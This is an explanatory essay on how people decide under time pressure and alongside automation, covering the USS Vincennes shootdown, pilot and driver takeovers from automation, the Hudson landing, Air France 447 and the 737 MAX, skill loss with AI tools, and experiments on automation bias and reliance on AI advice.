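The F-14 report came from a transponder signal. Aircraft reply to a ship's radio query with a code, and a sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen followed the plane, but he had to move the area his receiver covered by hand, and he left it around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The code appeared briefly, and Fogarty thought it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's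 main system recorded only the airliner's civilian code. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the plane again and got only a civilian reply, but he remained convinced it was an F-14.

One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard. Meanwhile, a shell had jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

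The crew warned the aircraft repeatedly on military and civilian emergency channels and took its silence as a sign of hostility. But airliners can't normally receive the military channel, and the pilots were probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civilian one. It was also unclear which aircraft the warnings were for. If nine in ten attackers and eight in ten airline pilots would have failed to answer, silence would have raised the odds of an attack by only an eighth (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125).

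Until the plane was about 15 miles away, Rogers received accurate reports of its altitude. Then the tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending. He feared that the others had forgotten the plane while they fought the gunboats, so he repeated his warnings whenever the channel was free, and by the end he was shouting. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing.

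Seven minutes and 5 seconds passed between first detection of the aircraft and the order to fire, and Captain Rogers knew of a possible threat for only the last 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in the US Department of Defense report that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, where it might launch its own missiles. It was covering five or six miles a minute, so by holding fire at 20 miles he gained nearly two minutes. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

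### Why the crew saw a fighter

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which the coordinator, once he believed an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. An attacking fighter would probably dive, so he reported a dive. Some of the poor decisions in Klein's database had a similar cause.

Stress is a plausible part of the explanation, and Fogarty thought it might have played a major role. The crew had been in a gun battle for several minutes and on alert for longer, so both waves of hormones could have begun. But nobody measured their stress, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. Stress alone also doesn't explain the direction of the error. Poor working memory should make people mistake climbing for descending and descending for climbing, but several of the crew made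 the same mistake, the one that fitted an attack.

Expectation explains the direction of the error, and experience may have strengthened that expectation. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft and only 2 airliners. Crews who remembered those challenges could easily have concluded that a suspicious aircraft was almost always military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in a single week, and the ships had no reason to challenge most of them.

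Expectation can't fully explain Rogers's judgment either. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, and its crew also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Its captain decided the plane was no threat to his ship, and some of his crew were calling out that it was an airliner. His decision was easier because he wasn't fighting gunboats and the plane wasn't heading toward him. His judgment shows that the evidence could be read differently, but not that he would have read it that way in Rogers's place.

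The ship's displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and remember the previous number to tell whether the plane was rising or falling. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have mixed up altitude and distance, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Distance was falling, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. This explanation is simpler than unconscious distortion, but it doesn't account for the air-warfare officer's failure to look at his own console.

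Other critics blame Rogers. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, later wrote that the Vincennes had seemed to lack restraint in the weeks before. In 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles reported in *Newsweek* that the ship had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats. If they are right, Rogers's conduct helps explain why his crew were in a battle. It doesn't explain the false altitude reports, and Rogers did refuse his air-warfare officer's request to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away.

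The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been decisive. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified aircraft was heading for his ship and didn't answer. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. Fogarty's point is important because the correct information was on board throughout, though no one can know whether relying on it would have changed the decision.

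The crew's later testimony is weak evidence of what they saw. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time they fired. The plane passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The mistaken belief also spread beyond the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

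### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended research on stress in modern warships, and the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why TADMUS researchers concentrated on ambiguous situations. Crews usually consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more suspicious, but many fly in between, as Flight 655 did in its last two minutes. To judge such an aircraft, a crew may need to combine about a dozen pieces of information, and it may have to judge several aircraft at once.

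Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced teams practicing in a simulator confused similar track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. These are much the same errors as on the Vincennes, but the simulator teams were in no physical danger. Heavy workload and confusing information may therefore be enough to cause such errors, and fear may make them worse.

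The researchers designed a display to reduce how much the crew has to remember. It plots where each aircraft has been, and an arrow shows whether it is climbing or descending. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. To judge an aircraft a threat, for instance, the crew may have to assume that it is armed, which they could check by sending a friendly plane to look.

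Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with an earlier version of the new display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the important aircraft in the early and middle parts of a scenario and were more likely to defend themselves in time against real threats. They also spent less time asking one another about speed and altitude. Morrison and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the display helped, and they reported no direct count of how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the mistake that had prompted the program.

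The program's training dealt largely with teamwork. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) taught naval teams to volunteer important information when the workload rose, and these teams outperformed teams without the training. Another method was team self-correction, in which members review each exercise together, recall specific examples of good and bad teamwork, and agree on what to do differently. A team with this habit might have been quicker to question a shouted report on the Vincennes.

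Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned a final experiment to test the training and the display together. The complete training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so they gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over stress management, even though the Navy had started the program because it was worried about stress.

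### Practicing under pressure

Pressure training has people practice a skill while they are anxious. In *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (2020), Low, Sandercock and colleagues combined ten studies from sport and four from law enforcement, with 394 participants in total. People who had trained under pressure later performed 0.85 standard deviations better under pressure than those who had practiced without it. Excluding one study of SWAT trainees that had an unusually large effect reduced the difference to 0.67, with a margin of error from 0.41 to 0.94. At 0.67, the average person with pressure training would outperform about 75 percent of those without it.

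Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had one group of police officers practice shooting against an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges, while another group practiced without that threat. Before the training, officers in both groups shot less accurately when the opponent could fire at them. Afterward, only the group that had practiced without the threat still did. The benefit of training under threat was still present four months later.

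Training under pressure seems to improve performance without making people calmer. In a study of dart players, those who had trained under pressure and those who hadn't were all still anxious and tried harder in the final test, but only the first group turned the extra effort into better throws. Low and colleagues suggest that people learn to direct their effort at the task instead of worrying about the pressure. If so, an instructor shouldn't judge the training by whether trainees feel less nervous.

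Little is known about how well the benefits of practicing under pressure transfer to real emergencies. The 14 studies tested people on the same skills they had practiced, usually under the same kind of pressure, and only one, a police study, checked whether the benefit lasted. A study of young cricketers found an improvement in real matches, but it measured overall performance rather than performance at the tensest moments. All four law-enforcement studies trained shooting skills. None of the studies tested whether commanders become better at recognizing that a first impression is wrong.

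The Vincennes's crew had practiced a similar decision eight weeks earlier, in an exercise near the Philippines. They had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic, but they were not under fire. After the disaster, Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include some drones that fly like airliners and send civilian codes, so that crews would also practice holding their fire.

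## Taking over from automation by surprise

The crew of the Vincennes were on alert when the airliner appeared, but people who supervise an automated system usually expect nothing to happen. The system may run without a fault for months, then suddenly switch off or do something strange. A takeover is the moment when a person must resume control. Time pressure and stress affect takeovers as they do other emergencies, but in a takeover the person also hasn't been doing the work, and may have only a vague idea of what was going on before the alarm.

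### From alarm to action

Suppose a car is driving itself along a highway while its driver reads messages on a phone. The lane markings disappear at some roadworks, and a chime tells the driver to take over. The driver then has to:

1. notice the chime and look up
2. get over the startle, if the chime was loud enough to cause one
3. work out what the car was doing and what is around it
4. choose whether to brake, steer or hold the lane
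5. put down the phone, take the wheel and act.

People can act before they have finished the earlier steps. A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves without checking the mirror has reacted quickly but doesn't yet know whether the next lane is empty.

Startle is a reflex triggered by a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. The person flinches and their heart races, and the reflex passes within seconds. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what the person expected. It can last much longer, because the person has to find a new explanation that fits. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that each can occur without the other. A thunderclap can startle someone who saw the lightning and expected the sound. A fuel gauge that has slowly dropped too low may surprise a pilot without startling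 them.

A startled person mainly needs a moment to recover, while a surprised person needs information. A project for EASA, the European aviation regulator, taught airline pilots a technique for managing startle and tested it in a simulator. Pilots who used it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. That should help with surprise too, though pilots may still misinterpret the information they collect.

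### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in self-driving cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the alarm, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

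The range is so wide partly because the experiments asked for different things. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Where a collision was imminent or researchers had told drivers to react as fast as possible, the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds where there was little urgency. Comparisons within the same studies show what else made a difference:

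| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Alarm with sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

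The average of 2.72 seconds is probably shorter than drivers would take on the road. Most of the studies tested the same people under more than one condition, so many participants had already practiced a takeover, and only five studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues also warn that crashes are likely to come from unusually slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and an average does not show these.

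A more basic problem is that takeover time measures when drivers first act, not whether they act correctly. In some of the studies, drivers with little time reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review, which concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. If that is right, a car designer who allowed 3 seconds because drivers can touch the wheel by then would give fully distracted drivers less than half the time they need.

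### A familiar emergency in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots can struggle with unexpected emergencies, even though they practice emergencies regularly and should cope with surprise better than most drivers. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they knew from training. But the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in circumstances they had not met before.

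Casner's explanation is that people in a drill know exactly what is coming and when. The pilots had practiced responding to an emergency but had little practice recognizing one. In terms of the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, they had learned the action but not enough of the cues that should bring it to mind.

Casner and his colleagues changed the circumstances of the emergencies, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from surprise itself. Landman and colleagues kept the emergency the same, using an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, a pilot has to push the nose down, even if the aircraft is already falling. Twenty airline pilots practiced this recovery and then went through the same stall twice.

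The pilots knew one stall was coming. Before the other, the researchers had led them to believe that the next part of the experiment was about illusions of motion. Just as that stall began, the researchers asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments.

The researchers checked four parts of the recovery, such as whether the pilot started by pushing the nose down. No pilot did better when surprised. Six did equally well, six missed one more part, three missed two more and five missed three more. On average, the pilots missed 1.35 more of the four parts when surprised. They reported about the same anxiety both times, and their heart rates rose by a similar amount, so fear doesn't seem to explain the difference. One pilot recalled that he "had to think for a moment and regain control". Looking away from the instruments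 may account for some of the difference. All the pilots still recovered without dropping dangerously far.

The same researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. In a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, ten pilots practiced engine and rudder failures that varied in timing and order, without knowing which would come next. Another ten practiced the failures in predictable blocks. All twenty pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which an engine lost most of its power after takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four lost control in the air.

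The practice lasted about half an hour and the test came soon afterward, so we don't know how long the benefit would last. During practice, the pilots in the varied program took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly it went would have picked the worse program.

The experiment also gives an idea of how long it can take to understand a problem. In a separate test, the airspeed display began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. That is more than 40 times as long as the average driver took to touch the brake or wheel, though for some of that time the error was too small to notice.

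### Why automation takes away practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation deprives people of the practice they need for the rare cases it leaves to them. She pointed out that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to include handling abnormal conditions, because such conditions are hard to predict.

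Operators gradually lose manual skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has spent years watching a computer make the adjustments may control the process like a beginner again. If the readings swing after a takeover, this person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have mishandled the controls.

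Operators also forget how the plant works, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were relying on what they had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never have that experience.

Even an operator who has kept these skills needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator finds out only when the system can no longer compensate.

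Asking people to watch the system closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. People also tend to stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time, which is one form of automation bias. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check every decision as the computer makes it.

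Bainbridge's solutions depend on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Germany's 30-minute rule for nuclear reactors follows similar reasoning.

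Pilots can't shut down an aircraft in flight, so they have to stay in practice. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or train on simulators. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since they rarely get to intervene. Her article is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how fast people lose their skills. But it explains why a system's good record isn't evidence that its operators could take over from it.

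### The Hudson River landing

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived. With no warning, the crew had to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, although this wasn't strictly a takeover from automation because the autopilot had not failed.

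The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Its report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), states that pilots who turned back immediately landed successfully at an airport in 8 of 15 simulator runs. They succeeded in 5 of 7 attempts at one LaGuardia runway, 2 of 6 at another, and 1 of 2 at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey.

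These pilots knew what was going to happen and had already been told where to go. The investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognize the loss of thrust and decide what to do. It failed, even though the pilots were aiming for the runway where pilots had done best. One run doesn't prove that a landing was impossible, but arithmetic is consistent with the result. An A320 gliding at its best speed without engines descends about 1,600 feet a minute and covers about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. In 35 seconds it would lose about 930 feet, a third of the height it had when the birds struck, and 2.3 miles of range.

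Sullenberger told the NTSB that returning to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had turned back and found he couldn't reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. Teterboro also seemed too far, but the river was long, wide and smooth enough to land on. He judged each option on whether it would work, much as the RPD model predicts. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB endorsed the decision to ditch rather than try for an airport.

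The first officer had just completed his training, so he knew at once which checklist to use and where to find it. But Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have much more time, and the pilots did not finish even the first of its three parts. Immediately after the engines lost thrust, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although that step came well down the checklist.

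*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset that procedures and automation depend on, as well as a source of error. Sullenberger's departure from the checklist is a good example of its value. Departures can also be mistakes, as with Butler and colleagues' fire commanders, and a crew needs to understand the situation to tell a useful departure from a mistake.

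### Four minutes on Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, states that the captain had left two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

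The aircraft was still flying normally. Its pilots could have kept it level at a steady power setting until the readings recovered about a minute later. Instead, the copilot at the controls rolled the aircraft from side to side and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The investigators thought startle and shock could explain this first reaction. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did not think startle and shock could explain why he kept pulling the nose up.

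The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognized the stall. To recover, they needed to lower the nose and keep it down. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the nose was still 16 degrees up at the last recorded moment, while the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

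The instruments made the situation harder to understand. The pilots had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

The Air France crew had slightly more time than Sullenberger's, so time alone can't explain the different outcomes. Sullenberger quickly knew he had lost both engines and could spend the remaining time deciding where to land. The Air France pilots had to work out what was wrong from contradictory cues. According to the investigators, their failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their teamwork made each other worse. The captain, an expert coming in from outside, should have been able to see the problem afresh, but the cues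 that had started it were gone by the time he arrived.

### The four-second assumption on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail if a sensor indicated that the wings were close to a stall. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. They could correct it by pulling back on the control column and adjusting the tail electrically. If the tail kept moving, they were supposed to turn off the two switches that powered its motor, following a procedure they already knew.

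In October 2018, soon after Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated system that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. The sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the crew got alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer looked for a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The pilots countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times but never used the switches that would have stopped them, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard.

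A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They turned off the switches after the nose had gone down several times. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could watch while the other two flew.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 turned off the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel to move the tail back. They switched the power on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

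American investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the tail movement in a simulator without the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that failure would set off. Even in a simulator, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. In an A320 simulator experiment with 16 pilots, reactions to unreliable airspeed took longer still, averaging 43 seconds for airline pilots and 23 for test pilots.

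The Lion Air pilots reacted to the nose going down, so four seconds may be a reasonable estimate for a first response, but not for working out which of several alarms mattered and what had caused them all. A designer who assumes a quick response needs to test that assumption with every alarm the fault would set off, on pilots who don't know it is coming.

### Losing skill to AI tools

Software engineers may soon face the problem Bainbridge described. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) discusses AI tools that investigate failures in online services and often fix them without waking an engineer. Engineers used to learn how their systems fail by handling these routine incidents. Kalache predicts that the average incident will get shorter, but difficult ones will take much longer to resolve.

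The average resolution time could hide this change from managers. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take 30 minutes each and 5 difficult ones that take two hours. The average is 34.5 minutes. If AI cuts the routine incidents to 5 minutes but the engineers, now out of practice, need four hours for each difficult one, the average falls by more than half, to under 17 minutes, even though the difficult incidents take twice as long.

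Kalache gives no measurements to support the prediction, and works for a company that makes incident-response tools and has helped develop simulations for engineers. Better evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centers introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it.

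The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study compared different patients at different times, so something other than loss of skill could have contributed. The doctors also weren't responding to an emergency, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would cope if they had to take over suddenly.

People who start with AI may never acquire the skill to take over from it. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which is what a person has to do when the AI fails. Developers who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The experiment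 covered only one short task.

Kalache recommends regular simulations in which engineers have to investigate an outage themselves, because reading an AI's explanation is no substitute for practice. Airline captains in the United States already have to train or take a check in simulations every six months. The experiments with pilots suggest that the outages should vary and come without warning. Engineers who rehearse the same failure every few months may get very good at that drill but not recognize the failure in another form.

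## Following or overruling a machine's advice in a hurry

When an AI tool can't fix an outage and wakes an engineer, it may already have proposed a cause and a remedy. The engineer then has to decide whether to believe it. Checking uses up some of the time available to decide, but skipping the check leaves the decision to the machine.

### Relying too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

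The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example, because the crew disregarded what the ship's own system had recorded.

One explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work.

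People are also more likely to miss an automated system's failures when their attention is divided. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed only about a third of its failures. They noticed far more when watching the engines was their only task.

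People also learn to trust a machine that works well, which can leave them less prepared for a rare mistake. In the same research, volunteers whose system kept switching between high and low reliability caught about four in five of its failures.

Finally, people may feel less responsible when they share work with a machine, as they sometimes do in a group. This is harder to establish, because someone who doesn't check the machine's advice may instead be busy or trust the machine.

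Time pressure should strengthen some of these causes more than others. It leaves a person less time to check the machine's advice and less attention to spare, but it doesn't change how much trust they have built up over months.

### When agreeing is the right choice

Agreeing with a machine isn't a bias in itself. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its supervisor corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 9 of the correct answers. Together they get 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 right, 3 fewer than the machine alone.

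In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They told participants, truthfully, that the simulated facial recognition system advising them was right 92.3 percent of the time. The advice made participants more accurate, but on average they still did worse than if they had always agreed with the system.

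*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To judge whether people rely on a machine too much, researchers therefore need to know how often people accept its incorrect advice and reject its correct advice, as well as how often they agree with it.

A machine's overall accuracy can also mislead people in an emergency, because the emergency may be unlike the situations in which that accuracy was measured. An operator who knows that a technician has just unplugged a sensor has good reason to reject a diagnosis based on that sensor, however accurate the machine usually is. A vague feeling that the machine is wrong is a much weaker reason to overrule it.

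### Students, pilots and a false engine fire

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. The aid failed to report six problems. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these problems, compared with 59 percent for students with it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students followed about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

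Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found similar errors among 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about half of the problems that the automation failed to report. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although the other engine readings were normal.

Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable precaution, since a real fire could destroy the aircraft and it can usually fly on its remaining engines. But many of the pilots later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. This suggests the message changed what they believed they had seen, as well as what they did.

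Warning the pilots that they would have to account for their performance did not reduce their errors, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An organization that wants people to check advice should therefore make clear that accuracy matters as well as speed.

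Pairs of students made both kinds of error about as often as students working alone, and a follow-up with professional pilots found no clear advantage for two-person crews. Two people who look at the same display and trust it equally can easily make the same mistake. A second person is more useful if they check a different source of information.

### Ten seconds to judge a tumor sample

Before a laboratory tests a tumor's DNA, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumor cells in the sample. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this task to study how experts take advice from AI when they have little time.

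The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI, a working system, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

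The researchers measured how far each person's answer moved from their earlier estimate, compared with how far it remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

Someone who first estimated 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 40 percent and then answered 30 percent would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the person kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

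| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error without AI (percentage points)** | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| **Average error with AI (percentage points)** | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| **Average reliance on AI** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **Correct judgments changed to match wrong advice** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points)** | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 2 percent of the time). But the AI reduced the average error, so greater reliance was not necessarily a mistake.

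The researchers counted a change as harmful if a participant moved an estimate from the correct side of a threshold to the wrong side to match the AI. The threshold was 25 percent tumor cells, the minimum for one common DNA test. Participants made harmful changes in about 7 percent of their judgments, with or without the countdown. That figure includes judgments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. Participants crossed the threshold to match the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were harmful.

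Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance.

A more basic weakness of the reliance measure is that it doesn't show whether an answer moved toward or away from the AI's estimate. If the person in the example had answered 10, moving away from it, the score would still have been 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. A pathologist who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would also score above zero. Hurried answers are probably less consistent, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may reflect inconsistency.

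A second analysis, which does take direction into account, gives a similar result. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the pathologists' own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis can still overstate the AI's influence. The AI and the pathologists were estimating the same quantity, so the AI's estimate would help predict the pathologists' second answers even if they had never seen it.

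The group's earlier papers don't independently confirm the finding. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported results from this experiment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a rise in reliance from 0.49 to 0.55, but it almost certainly analyzes the same data, because its 28 participants had the same ages and experience and did the same task.

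In that paper, participants gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own (0.60) than when it was further away (0.43). This preference seemed weaker under the countdown. Hurried experts may therefore be somewhat more open to advice that contradicts them, which helps only if the advice is good.

### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult a chatbot on six of them. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. Some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the others had no limit.

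| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot** | 47% | 33% |
| **Correct when a chatbot was available** | 52% | 39% |
| **Consulted the chatbot** | 54% | 50% |
| **Followed it when it was right** | 80% | 67% |
| **Followed it when it was wrong** | 75% | 72% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but they did not consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. They followed its right answers less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people did slightly better than without one. Its wrong answers were ones that many people would have given anyway.

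Participants also had to take time to open the chatbot and ask it a question, whereas the pathologists already had the AI's estimate in front of them. Time pressure may therefore increase reliance on visible advice more than on advice people have to seek out.

In the face-matching experiment, participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, saw the system's advice and then answered again. They followed the advice more after a 2-second look, and it improved their accuracy most then. But Hua and colleagues did not find that participants accepted wrong advice more often after the shorter look. Each participant saw only two wrong answers from the system at each viewing time, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

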